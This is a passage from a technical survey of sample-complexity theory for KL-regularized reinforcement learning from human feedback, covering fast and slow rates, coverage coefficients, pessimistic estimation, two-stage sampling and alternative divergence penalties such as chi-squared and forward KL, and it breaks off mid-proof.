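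Zhao, Ji and colleagues emphasize that the definition of the gap depends on the penalty. The gap is β · KL(π̂‖π*), so a gap of 0.01 corresponds to a divergence from the best policy of 0.1 when β = 0.1, but of 10 when β = 0.001. In the second case, the learned policy can be very different from the best one. The fast rate applies once the divergence is below about 1, when the learned policy is already fairly close to the best one.

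Getting that close takes about 1/β² labels, leaving out log N. This is 100 labels at β = 0.1 and 10,000 at β = 0.01. Up to this point, halving the gap takes four times as many labels, and afterwards it takes twice as many. A smaller β lengthens the slow phase and means each later improvement needs more labels, because the number of labels in the fast phase is proportional to 1/β.

Log cosh is smooth and the rate changes gradually, though Ji, Di and colleagues call the change a "phase transition". Their upper and lower bounds are both of order β between the two rates, up to logarithmic factors. With offline data, poor coverage raises the number of labels at which the rate changes. Liu also found a gradual change when simulating a problem with several decision steps, using four values of β and between 100 and 30 million samples per action in each state. The worst-case gap fell first like 1/√n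 and later like 1/n, and stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted minimum throughout. In online learning, the corresponding change is from regret of order √T to logarithmic regret, and the slope of the regret curves simulated by Ji, Zhao and colleagues also decreased gradually.

### When the reference policy is already good enough

At the other extreme, a very large β makes learning unnecessary. The best policy then stays so close to the reference policy that a learner can output the reference policy unchanged. Let r̄ be the average reward under the reference policy. The formula for the Gibbs policy gives its gap as

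J(π*) − J(π_ref) = β · KL(π_ref‖π*) = β log E_ref[ exp( (r − r̄)/β ) ].

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the last expression. For any random variable X whose values lie in an interval of length 1, log E[exp(s(X − E[X]))] is at most s²/8. With rewards between 0 and 1 and s = 1/β,

**J(π*) − J(π_ref) ≤ 1/(8β).**

Liu proves a version of this bound for problems with several decision steps, and the same argument with one step gives the version here. If ε is at least 1/(8β), the learner needs no labels, however large the reward class is and however poorly the reference policy covers the responses. For ε = 0.01, this means β must be at least 12.5.

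The bound is nearly exact in some problems. If two responses have rewards 0 and 1 and the reference policy is uniform, the reference policy's gap is the hedging cost with d = 1. At β = 1 this gap is 0.120, and the bound is 0.125. The bound is looser in the earlier three-response example, where the gap at β = 1 is 0.035.

The lower bound formula must therefore fail when β is large enough. At β = 20 and ε = 0.01, it would require on the order of 5 labels for each unit of log N, which could be many labels for a large reward class, even though the reference policy's gap is at most 0.00625, already below ε. The condition β < 1/4 excludes this case because it makes 1/(8β) greater than 1/2, while ε is below 1/256. Liu likewise concludes that the lower bound for several decision steps needs some restriction on ε.

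The following table gives the orders of magnitude for ε = 0.01, for each unit of log N:

| β | 1/(βε) | Labels required | Saving over 1/ε² = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 times |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | Complete |

The rate improves from 1/ε² to 1/ε in the third and fourth rows. In the first two, it is still 1/ε². In the last, the number of labels does not depend on ε until ε falls below 1/(8β). The large savings at high β come partly from an easier task, since there is less to gain by moving away from the reference policy. At β = 1, no learner can improve J by more than 0.125 over the reference policy.

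### What "for sufficiently small ε" hides

Zhao and colleagues state a sample complexity of order 1/ε "when ε is sufficiently small". This is correct for any fixed β, but it omits the threshold, which is β itself up to a constant. When the penalty is weak, ε must therefore be very small before the 1/ε rate applies. Ji, Di and colleagues describe the same restriction in terms of sample size, noting that earlier results achieve a gap of order 1/n only when the regularization is sufficiently strong. With n labels in the two-response problem, that means a β above roughly 1/√n.

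The description also assumes that β stays fixed while ε shrinks. If β shrinks too, the rate can lie anywhere between 1/ε and 1/ε². For example, 1/(βε) equals 1/ε^1.5 when β = √ε, and 1/ε² when β = ε.

This matters when a small penalty is used to approximate plain reward maximization. With K responses and a uniform reference policy, a policy that always gives the best response incurs a penalty of β log K. Keeping that penalty at or below ε requires β ≤ ε/log K. For K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.0014, well below ε. Liu makes the same point for problems with several decision steps, where regularization used only to approximate the unregularized optimum returns the problem to the slow regime. The 1/ε² lower bound for plain reward therefore still holds.

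For the upper bound, "sufficiently small" can mean something much stricter than ε < β. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues first collects labels on responses from the reference policy, and then on responses from an intermediate policy that it trained on the first batch. The total number of labels is of order

max{ D²/β², 1/(βε) } · log N.

The coefficient D² measures how much larger the squared reward error can be on a single response than on average under the reference policy. The first term is the number of samples needed to bring the error on every possible response below β, where the second-order argument works well. The second term is larger than the first only when ε is below β/D². With β = 0.1 and D² = 100, the first term is 10,000, and the total starts to grow like 1/ε only when ε is below 0.001. At ε = 0.01, this guarantee is no better than the 1/ε² = 10,000 samples the learner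 would need without a penalty.

In the problem Zhao and colleagues use for their lower bound, D² is proportional to the number of prompts, M, so their upper and lower bounds match there only when ε is below about β/M. With 1,000 prompts and β = 0.1, that threshold is about 0.0001.

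## How well the reference policy must cover the responses

The second-order bound averages the squared reward error over responses from the intermediate policy π_γ, but offline labels are collected on responses from the reference policy. If π_γ often gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 tries, a reward model can fit the data well and still be very wrong about that response. The mean squared error under π_γ can then be thousands of times larger than the error on the data. Theorists bound this ratio with coverage coefficients, also called *concentrability* coefficients, and most fast-rate guarantees require a number of labels proportional to one of them.

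### Measures of coverage

The simplest measures of coverage use the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is how many times as often a policy π gives a response as the reference policy does. If the ratio never exceeds 10, the mean squared error under π is at most 10 times its value under π_ref.

**All-policy concentrability** is the largest ratio over all policies in the class and all responses. If the class contains every policy, it equals one over the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to a response. **Single-policy concentrability**, C*, is the largest ratio for the optimal regularized policy π*. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure between these two, a **local** coefficient equal to the largest ratio among policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most a chosen radius.

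Density ratios ignore what the learner knows about the reward function. If a reward model judges responses by a few features, labels on common responses also carry information about rare responses with the same features. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure coverage through the reward class. For a response y to a prompt x, let D²(x, y) be the largest value of

( g(x, y) − h(x, y) )² / E_ref[ (g − h)² ]

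over all pairs of reward functions g and h in the class. If D²(x, y) is 10, two functions with a mean squared difference of 0.01 on the reference policy's responses can differ by at most √0.1, or about 0.32, on y. The all-policy coefficient **D²** is the largest value of D²(x, y). The single-policy coefficient **D²_π***, which Zhao, Ji and colleagues use, is the average of D²(x, y) over responses from π*.

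If any reward function is possible, D²(x, y) is one over the probability of the pair (x, y) in the data, because g and h could agree everywhere except at that pair. The following table gives all the measures for the earlier example, where the reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. In the last two rows, the learner already knows that the rewards are in the proportion 0.2 : 0.5 : 1 and has to estimate only their common scale.

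| Measure | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All-policy density ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Local density ratio, smallest ball containing π* | 1.93 | 9.81 |
| Single-policy density ratio, C* | 1.81 | 9.78 |
| D², any reward function | 10 | 10 |
| D²_π*, any reward function | 3.73 | 9.85 |
| D², one unknown scale | 5.03 | 5.03 |
| D²_π*, one unknown scale | 1.42 | 4.94 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy stays near the reference policy, and the single-policy measures are much smaller than the all-policy ones. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always gives C, the rarest response in the data, so covering this one policy is nearly as hard as covering all of them. Single-policy coverage is much easier than all-policy coverage when the rare responses are bad.

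The two families of measures also differ in how they depend on the number of prompts. If there were 1,000 equally likely copies of this prompt, with no known relation between their rewards, the density ratios would stay the same, but both coefficients for an arbitrary reward function would grow a thousandfold.

Either C* or D²_π* can be the smaller. Zhao, Ji and colleagues describe a problem with three responses in which the third has all the features of the other two, so its reward is the sum of theirs. The reference policy rarely gives the third response, so C* can be arbitrarily large. But labels on the first two responses determine the third reward, so D²_π* is at most 12. In another of their examples, each response has its own feature, and D²_π* is larger than C* by a factor of about the number of features. With S prompts and A responses to each, D²_π* never exceeds S·A·C*.

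Preference labels reveal only reward differences, so the definition for them allows a constant shift of g − h at each prompt. It also replaces the mean square in the denominator with the variance over responses to the same prompt.

### How far the penalty limits C*

The Gibbs formula bounds C* whatever the reference policy is. The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and Z is an average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so it is at least the value of exp(r/β) at the lowest reward. If the rewards lie in an interval of length R, then

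**C* ≤ exp(R/β).**

With R = 1, the bound is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. The actual ratio can be much smaller. In the three-response example it is 9.8 at β = 0.1, because a response with a reference probability of 0.1 can become at most ten times as likely. Long texts have tiny reference probabilities, so for them this second limit is too loose to help much.

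The exponential growth in the bound can reflect a real need for samples. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), earlier worst-case proofs show that a learner starting from the base model, whether online or offline, may need a number of samples exponential in 1/β, roughly equal to the coverage of the target policy.

A small KL divergence alone gives a weaker guarantee than the Gibbs formula. Suppose a policy gives some response 1% of the time, and the reference policy gives it once in 2.2 million tries. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be only about 0.09, but the density ratio for that response is 22,000. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can grow exponentially with the radius of the KL ball, so they assume the local coefficient is reasonably small.

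Song and colleagues use the coverage coefficient to compare two ways of learning from the same fixed set of preference labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy to the labelled responses without a separate reward model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage, and that without it the learned policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. Local coverage is enough for standard RLHF with a separate reward model, because that method measures the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy itself, which need no labels. When Song and colleagues added a KL term measured this way to DPO, the resulting policy had a higher win rate and a smaller KL divergence than plain DPO on a summarization task.

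Adding reference models does not widen the coverage. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi et al., 2025) solves the RLHF problem with a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties, one for each reference model. The optimum is again a Gibbs policy, whose reference policy is the normalized geometric mean of all the models. This mean gives a response zero probability if any one model does.

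The bound on C* also requires the labelled responses to come from π_ref, but developers may have labels for responses from another model or from people. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) allows for this by comparing π* with the policy that produced the data. The ratio between these two policies can be infinite even when the data contain every good response, because π* is a Gibbs policy and gives some probability to every response that π_ref can produce. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, a dataset without response A makes C* infinite, although a policy that never gives A and is otherwise optimal loses only 0.0002.

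*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by summing the ratios only over a set of well-covered responses. The bound then has a separate term proportional to the probability that π* assigns to responses outside that set.

### Why plain least squares must cover every policy

Suppose the learner fits a reward function to n scored responses from the reference policy by least squares and outputs its Gibbs policy. The errors in its estimate then help to determine the intermediate policy π_γ. If the learner overestimates a response, every policy between π* and the learner's policy gives that response more often than π* does. Good coverage of π* therefore does not imply good coverage of π_γ. The safe solution is to use D², which bounds the squared error on every response. This gives a sample complexity of order

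D² · (log N)/(βε).

Zhao, Ji and colleagues derive this offline guarantee from the analysis by Zhao and colleagues. A learner can also avoid relying on all-policy coverage, because exp(R/β) bounds the density ratio of every Gibbs policy, but the number of labels then grows exponentially in 1/β. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* lists these as the two known ways to get the fast rate without pessimism.

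An example shows the difficulty. Suppose a prompt has one standard answer with a reward of 0.5 and n unusual answers, each with a reward of 0.3. The reference policy gives the standard answer half the time and splits the remaining probability evenly among the unusual ones. The learner receives n labels, each 0 or 1, and estimates each answer's reward by its average label, or by 0 if it never saw the answer. At β = 0.1, C* is only 1.8.

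About 10% of the unusual answers get a perfect average, usually because they received only one label, which happened to be positive. Their estimated reward of 1 multiplies their weight by exp(10), so the learner's policy gives one of these answers about 93% of the time. This policy has a regularized gap of about 0.39, compared with 0.04 for the unchanged reference policy. Collecting more labels does not help if the number of unusual answers grows in proportion.

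Song and colleagues conjectured that the plain estimator fails under single-policy coverage. Liu proves such a failure for numerical scores, in a problem with a single decision, many rarely seen responses and a constant C*. When β is small, the plain estimator can lose a constant fraction of the largest possible value, while a pessimistic estimator does not.

### Collecting a second batch of labels

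A learner who can ask for new labels does not have to multiply D² by 1/(βε). The two-batch algorithm of Zhao and colleagues described earlier, *two-stage mixed-policy sampling*, works as follows:

1. Collect m labels on responses from the reference policy, with m of order (D²/β²) log N.
2. Fit a first reward estimate by least squares and compute its Gibbs policy, π̂₀.
3. Collect n more labels on responses from π̂₀, with n of order (log N)/(βε).
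4. Fit a second estimate to all the labels and output its Gibbs policy.

The first batch is large enough to bring the reward error on every response below β. The second estimate also uses this batch, so its error on every response is below β too.

This makes π̂₀ similar to the unknown policy π_γ. Both reward estimates are within β of the true reward, so the reward that defines π_γ differs from the first estimate by at most 2β on any response. The factors exp(r/β) then differ by a factor of at most e², and so do the sums that normalize them. The density ratio of π_γ to π̂₀ is therefore at most e⁴, or about 55, for every prompt and response. Sixteen times as many labels in the first stage would reduce the largest error to β/4 and the bound on the ratio to e.

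In the second stage, the labels come from π̂₀, so the mean squared error under π̂₀ is of order (log N)/n. The error under π_γ is at most 55 times as large, so the second-order bound gives a gap of order (log N)/(βn). The two stages together take on the order of (D²/β² + 1/(βε)) · log N labels, the total given earlier. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this is 20,000 labels for each unit of log N, compared with D²/(βε) = 1,000,000 for the single-stage guarantee. The two-stage method loses its advantage as ε approaches β, because the first stage alone then needs as many labels as the single-stage method.

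The algorithm changes the policy that produces the responses only once. Zhao and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since collecting human labels while the model keeps changing is expensive. The learner must know D², or an upper bound on it, to decide when to end the first stage. D² depends on the response that the reference policy covers least well. If any reward function is possible and the reference policy produces some response with probability one in a million, D² is at least a million, and at β = 0.1 the first stage needs 100 million labels for each unit of log N.

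Zhao and colleagues also analyse their method under local coverage, where its sample complexity is of order C_loc · (log N)/(βε), with C_loc the local coefficient. They compare this with Song and colleagues' guarantee of order C_loc²/ε². The new bound has the fast rate and a smaller power of C_loc, but the coefficient again multiplies the accuracy term. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it could be added instead.

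The KL ball that defines local coverage has radius 2/β when rewards are between 0 and 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, a policy inside this ball can give C 95% of the time, which makes the local coefficient 9.5, close to the all-policy value of 10. At β = 0.1 the radius is 20, and the ball contains a policy that always gives a response the reference policy gives only once in 485 million times. Local coverage is therefore not much easier to satisfy than all-policy coverage when the penalty is weak.

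### Pessimism makes coverage of the optimal policy sufficient

Zhao, Ji and colleagues remove the all-policy requirement without collecting new labels. Like Xiong and colleagues before them, they use pessimism, but they combine it with the second-order bound. Their algorithm, KL-PCB (for KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits), has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function ḡ to the offline scores by least squares.
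2. Subtract a penalty Γ(x, y) from each estimate. Γ is the square root of D²(x, y) times a confidence radius, whose square is of order (log N)/n.
3. Output the Gibbs policy for the lowered estimate r̂ = ḡ − Γ.

With high probability, the penalty Γ is at least |ḡ − r| for every prompt and response. The error Δ = r̂ − r is then between −2Γ and 0.

Since Δ is never positive, π* can replace the intermediate policy. Let G(γ) = E_γ[Δ²] be the mean squared error under π_γ. Raising γ adds more of Δ/β to the log-probabilities, so the derivative of any average under π_γ is 1/β times its covariance with Δ. For the average of Δ²,

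G′(γ) = (1/β) · ( E_γ[Δ³] − E_γ[Δ²] · E_γ[Δ] ).

The expression in brackets is never positive when Δ ≤ 0. If Y = −Δ, then Y ≥ 0, and Jensen's inequality gives E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]^(3/2) and E[Y²]^(1/2) ≥ E[Y], so E[Y³] ≥ E[Y²]·E[Y]. Substituting −Δ for Y proves the claim. With several prompts, the argument applies to each prompt separately.

G is therefore largest at γ = 0, where π_γ is the optimal policy, and

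**J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E_π*[Δ²].**

A pessimistic learner gives less probability to the responses it misjudges most, so its errors on them count for less under the policies between π* and π̂. Overestimating those responses has the opposite effect.

Suppose the optimal policy gives some response 1% of the time, β = 0.1, and the learner's reward estimate is wrong only for this response, by 0.5. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.025 whether the estimate is too low or too high. If it is too low, the learner almost never gives the response, and the gap is 0.001. If it is too high, the learner gives the response 60% of the time, and the gap is 0.21, about eight times the supposed bound.

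Pessimism also solves the example with n unusual answers. An answer with only one or two labels gets a penalty larger than 1, so its estimate is below zero even with a perfect score. The learner therefore gives the standard answer almost every time, which reduces its gap from 0.39 to about 0.013. The remaining gap exists because π* gives the unusual answers 12% of the time.

Inserting Γ into the bound gives a gap of at most (4/β) · E_π*[Γ²]. The average of D²(x, y) under π* is D²_π*, so for small enough ε the sample complexity is of order

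**D²_π* · (log N)/(βε).**

Xiong and colleagues obtained a sample complexity of 1/ε² under single-policy coverage, and the least-squares analysis gave 1/ε under all-policy coverage. KL-PCB achieves 1/ε under single-policy coverage.

The method is harder to run than to analyse, however, because the learner has to compute D²(x, y) for every response. It can do this by counting how often each response appears in the data if the list of responses is finite, or by using the covariance matrix of the features if rewards are linear. For neural networks, Zhao, Ji and colleagues refer only to heuristic approximations, which are not guaranteed to satisfy the condition that no estimate is too high.

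### What reference data cannot avoid

For labels from the reference policy, Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs, on some problem and for small enough ε, at least on the order of

**C* · min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² } · log N**

labels. The theorem covers values of β below about 0.36 and values of C* between 2 and exp(1/(4β)). Some upper limit on C* is unavoidable, since the penalty keeps C* below exp(1/β).

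The proof adapts the earlier two-response problem so that the learner rarely sees the response whose reward is unknown. Each prompt has a common response and a rare one, and the reference policy gives the rare one with probability 1/C. The common response has a reward of 1/2 − β log(C − 1). The rare one has a reward of either 1/2 + δ or 1/2 − δ, and the learner does not know which. Apart from the ±δ, the rare response has a reward advantage of β log(C − 1), which exactly offsets its rarity. The optimal policy therefore gives the rare response with odds of exp(δ/β) or exp(−δ/β), which are close to even when δ is small. With β = 0.1 and C = 10, the advantage is only 0.22.

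Hedging between the two cases loses β log cosh(δ/(2β)), as in the two-response problem with a uniform reference policy. But only one label in C concerns the rare response, so the learner needs C times as many labels. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi had earlier proved only that the number of labels must be at least of order C*. In the new bound, C* multiplies the accuracy term.

This is consistent with the additive bound for two-stage sampling, because that algorithm takes only some of its labels from the reference policy. With one such prompt, C = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the offline bound is of order 10/(βε) = 100,000. For the two-stage method, D² is 10, and the total is of order 1,000 + 10,000. After the first 1,000 labels, the intermediate policy gives the rare response about half the time, so nearly half of the later labels are informative. Online data helps here by improving coverage,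 which does not require deliberate exploration.

The upper and lower bounds for offline data depend on β and ε in the same way, but the coverage term is D²_π* in the upper bound and C* in the lower bound. KL-PCB can do better than the lower bound on problems where labels on one response are informative about others, because the lower bound concerns only the hardest problems for a given C*. D²_π* can also exceed C* by a factor as large as the number of prompts and responses. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough for the fast rate, and some dependence on it is necessary, but the exact dependence is still unknown for general reward classes.

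### The exact rate for finitely many responses

Ji, Di and colleagues settled the question, up to logarithmic factors, for S prompts with A possible responses each and no known relation between the rewards. The earlier upper and lower bounds are far apart in this case. Since D²_π* can be as large as S·A·C* and log N is about S·A, the upper bound on the gap is of order S²A²C*/(βn). The lower bound, which uses only two responses per prompt, is of order S·C*/(βn).

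The upper bound counts the difficulty of the problem twice. KL-PCB uses a penalty that must hold for the whole reward class at once, although here the learner can simply count labels. Ji, Di and colleagues replace it by one of order 1/√N(x, y), where N(x, y) is the number of labels for response y to prompt x. If prompt x has probability ρ(x), this number is about n·ρ(x)·π_ref(y|x). The squared penalty, averaged over π*, is then of order

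Σ ρ(x) π*(y|x) / ( n ρ(x) π_ref(y|x) ) = (1/n) · Σ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ S·A·C*/n,

and dividing by β gives the fast rate. For the slow rate, they use the first-order bound for pessimistic estimates, which says that the gap is at most the average of r − r̂ under π*. The same substitution and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give √(S·A·C*/n). Leaving out logarithmic factors, the gap is therefore of order

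- **S·A·C*/(βn)** when n is above S·A·C*/β², and
- **√(S·A·C*/n)** when n is below it.

Liu combines both cases into one sample complexity, S·A·C*/(ε · max{ε, β}). With 100 prompts, 10 responses each, C* = 5 and β = 0.1, the rate changes at about 500,000 labels, and reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 5 million labels.

Ji, Di and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order in both cases. When the penalty is strong, their proof uses many responses with uncertain rewards, as in the online lower bound described earlier.

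A weak penalty requires a different construction. The standard proof hides a single best response among A candidates. The optimal policy then nearly always gives that response, so C* is one over the response's reference probability. Adding candidates makes the best one harder to find but raises C* by the same factor, so the bound √(C*/n) gets no separate factor for A.

This link between A and C* does not hold when several responses are equally good. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and K of the A responses are worse than the rest. Without a penalty, a learner could always give the same good response, and that policy has a density ratio of A. A Gibbs policy must give all the good responses equal probability, however small β is, so C* is only A/(A − K). Having more good responses lowers C*, but it also makes the problem easier, because the learner can pick any of them. Ji, Di and colleagues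 show that the unavoidable loss is of order K/√(nA), up to logarithmic factors, and that the best compromise is K = 2A/3. C* is then 3 for any A, but the loss is still of order √(A/n). The upper bound therefore needs the factor A even when the reference policy covers the optimal policy well.

A language model has so many possible responses that these formulas are not useful if each response has its own unrelated reward. Ji, Di and colleagues leave more structured reward classes, even linear ones, to future work.

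### Simulations with different reference policies

Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested KL-PCB in three settings. In each, they plotted the log of the regularized gap against the log of the number of labels, n, so that a gap proportional to 1/n appears as a line with slope −1.

The first setting was a two-response problem from the proof of their lower bound, with several reference policies and 100 independent trials for each point. They fitted a slope for each reference policy by linear regression and report that the slopes agree with the predicted value of about −1. Worse coverage shifted the line upwards.

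The second problem had 100 responses, each with 20 random features, and rewards that are linear in the features. They compared a uniform reference policy with two that favour bad responses. One gives a random response 10% of the time and otherwise one of the four worst, so good responses appear 10 times less often than under the uniform policy. The other gives a random response 5% of the time and otherwise one of the twenty worst, so good responses appear 20 times less often. On a logarithmic scale, the curves for the three policies stayed a consistent distance apart, so coverage multiplies the gap by a roughly constant factor, as the bounds predict.

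The third experiment used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image was a prompt, and the ten digits were the possible responses. The features came from a trained image classifier. One reference policy chose a digit at random, and the other did so half the time and otherwise answered 0. The difference in coverage is mild, since the second policy chooses each digit other than 0 half as often as the first. With few labels, the second policy led to a considerably larger gap, but this difference vanished as the number of labels grew. This result is compatible with the lower bound, which implies a lasting factor only for the hardest problems. It also suggests that the coverage coefficient can overstate the harm from a poor reference policy on an ordinary problem.

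## Other divergences and their coverage requirements

With a reverse KL penalty, a learner needs more labels when the reference policy rarely produces the responses that are likely under the optimal policy. Using a different penalty can remove this coverage factor from the bound on the number of labels or make it larger, depending on the penalty.

Most of the alternatives are *f-divergences*. Each comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, called its generator, which acts on the density ratio of the two policies:

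D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[ f( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ].

Reverse KL is the f-divergence with generator x log x. For a general f-divergence D_f, the learner maximizes expected reward minus β · D_f, and the regularized gap is the difference in this objective between the best policy and the learner's policy.

### Two meanings of strong convexity

The term "strong convexity" can refer to two different properties of a penalty.

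Reverse KL is strongly convex as a function of the policy, for every reference policy. The earlier bound of R²/(4β) on the gap, where R is the range of the reward errors, relied only on this property of reverse KL, so it holds with a different constant for any penalty that is strongly convex in the policy.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. Preferences in this game can be cyclic, so there may be no reward function behind them. The gap is still at most proportional to the squared estimation error, and the proof needs no formula for the optimal policy. Regret then grows only like (log T)² if the features of the available responses vary enough in every direction. Fast rates are therefore not specific to KL, but this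 way of obtaining them still requires good coverage.

The *generator* can also be strongly convex, which means that f″(x) is at least some α > 0 for every x. This is a stronger requirement, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues show that it makes the penalty strongly convex in the policy, with modulus 4α in total variation. The converse fails for reverse KL, because the second derivative of its generator, x log x, is 1/x, which has no positive lower bound. At a density ratio of 1,000, the curvature is a thousandth of its value at 1. Responses with large ratios tend to have few labels.

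The standard example of a strongly convex generator is f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, which gives the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The second derivative of f is 1 everywhere, so α = 1.

### Moving the error onto the reference policy

For an α-strongly convex generator, Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a sample complexity of order

**(log N)/(αβε)**

for small enough ε, with no coverage coefficient. The learner fits the reward by least squares and outputs the best policy for that estimate, without pessimism. The same rate holds for Bradley–Terry preference labels.

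The optimal policy may have no closed form, so the proof instead uses V(g), the maximum of the regularized objective when the reward function is g. For reverse KL, V(g) is β log Z.

1. Raising the reward of response y slightly raises V at a rate equal to the probability that the best policy gives to y. The slope of V at the estimated reward r̂ is therefore the learner's policy π̂.
2. The learner's true objective value is V(r̂) + E_π̂[r − r̂], so its gap is V(r) − V(r̂) − E_π̂[r − r̂]. This is the height of V above its tangent at r̂, a quantity known as a Bregman divergence.
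3. The height is at most half the curvature of V times the squared reward error. V curves sharply where the penalty is nearly flat, because a small change in reward then moves the policy a long way.
4. The curvature of the penalty in the direction of π(y) is β f″(x)/π_ref(y), where x is the density ratio. The squared error on y therefore enters the bound with a weight of at most π_ref(y)/(β f″(x)).

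Since f″ is at least α, the gap is at most E_ref[Δ²]/(2αβ), where Δ is the reward error. The labeled responses also come from the reference policy, so E_ref[Δ²] is of order (log N)/n regardless of the optimal policy.

The weights in step 4 also show what happens under other penalties:

| Penalty | f(x) | f″(x) | Weight of the squared error, times β |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | (x − 1)²/2 | 1 | π_ref(y) |
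| Reverse KL | x log x | 1/x | π(y) |
| Forward KL | −log x | 1/x² | π(y)²/π_ref(y) |

Here π is a policy between the optimal policy and the learner's. Reverse KL averages the error over π, so it needs a coverage condition. Forward KL adds a factor of the density ratio.

One online algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) samples responses largely in proportion to these weights, so it collects more labels where reward errors matter most. Its gap after T rounds is of order 1/T. The paper's theory excludes the plain χ² penalty, whose best policy can give some responses zero probability.

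Curvature at large ratios determines the coverage requirement, but the 1/ε rate also requires curvature near the optimal policy. For the generator (x − 1)⁴, which is strictly convex but flat at x = 1, the proof technique in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* gives only 1/ε^1.5. The two-response problem shows that this slower rate is unavoidable. If the rewards are 1/2 + δ and 1/2 − δ, hedging loses an amount proportional to δ^(4/3) for small δ. Differences of order 1/√n cannot be reliably detected from n labels, so the loss can be of order n^(−2/3), and reducing it to ε takes on the order of 1/ε^1.5 labels.

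### Where the coverage cost goes

Zhao, Ji and colleagues explain the missing coverage term by the strength of the penalty, which keeps both the optimal and the learned policy close to the reference policy. A short calculation shows how close. At the optimum, f′(x) can differ between two responses by at most 1/β when rewards are between 0 and 1. Since f′ rises at a rate of at least α, no density ratio can exceed

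**1 + 1/(αβ).**

For χ² at β = 0.1, this limit is 11, whereas for reverse KL it is exp(1/β), or about 22,000. The factor 1/(αβ) in the sample complexity is therefore always at least C* − 1. Good coverage is no longer a separate assumption, but a developer who wants the policy to move further from the reference must choose a smaller β, which increases this factor.

The factor log N also remains. In the earlier example with one standard answer and n unusual ones, plain least squares with n labels had a gap of 0.39 under reverse KL at β = 0.1. Under χ² at the same β, the learner gives answers whose labels happened to average a perfect score about 31% of the time instead of 93%, and its gap is 0.11. The unchanged reference policy would still do better, with a gap of 0.05. This is consistent with the theorem because log N grows with the number of unrelated answers.

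The lower bound has the same form, (log N)/(αβε) for small enough ε. Its proof uses two responses with rewards 1/2 ± δ and a uniform reference policy, repeated over many prompts. Hedging between the two responses gives a loss of δ²/(2αβ), which for α = 1 is also the loss under reverse KL when δ is small. The χ² penalty therefore doesn't reduce sample complexity relative to reverse KL when coverage is good. The construction requires δ ≤ αβ. For larger δ, the best policy gives the worse response zero probability and the loss from hedging becomes linear in δ, as it does for reverse KL under a weak penalty.

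Zhao, Ji and colleagues repeated their three simulations with χ² divergence. In the two-response problem, the gap again fell roughly like 1/n, but it did not depend on the reference policy. When they reduced α in proportion to 1/n, the gap stayed level, as expected from a bound of order 1/(αβn). In the problem with 100 responses and linear rewards, the curves for the three reference policies nearly coincided at large sample sizes, whereas they had stayed apart under reverse KL. On the MNIST digits, the difference between the two reference policies disappeared at moderate sample sizes.

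### Forward KL

The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference policy. It becomes very large when the trained policy gives almost no probability to a response that the reference policy produces. Developers can also optimize forward KL without intending to, because differentiating certain common estimates of reverse KL produces the gradient of forward KL, according to work cited in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization*.

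The optimal policy for the objective E[r] − β · KL(π_ref‖π) is

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Forward KL lacks a strongly convex generator, since the generator's second derivative, 1/x², falls to zero even faster than 1/x as x grows. Forward KL is strongly convex in the policy, but only with a modulus proportional to the smallest reference probability. For example, if two responses each have a reference probability of 0.001 and a policy splits nearly all its probability between them, moving some probability from one to the other hardly changes the penalty. An analysis based on this modulus would give a label requirement inversely proportional to the smallest reference probability, which is extremely small for long texts.

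Aminian, Asadi and colleagues proved a rate of 1/ε² for forward KL, assuming the data cover every policy in a neighbourhood of the reference. The 2026 paper proves a rate of 1/ε under single-policy coverage. Its algorithm is a forward-KL version of the pessimistic KL-PCB, but the proof for KL-PCB does not apply because the error under the intermediate policies need not be largest at π*. The new proof compares two expressions for the gap. Let u = π̂(y)/π*(y), and let Δ = r̂ − r, which is never positive for a pessimistic learner.

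1. The gap equals β · E_ref[u − 1 − log u] exactly.
2. Because π̂ is the best policy for r̂, the gap is also at most E_π*[−Δ · (1 − u)].
3. Doubling the second expression and applying the Fenchel–Young inequality, which bounds a product by a sum of two convex functions, splits it into one copy of the first expression and a remainder that does not involve π̂.
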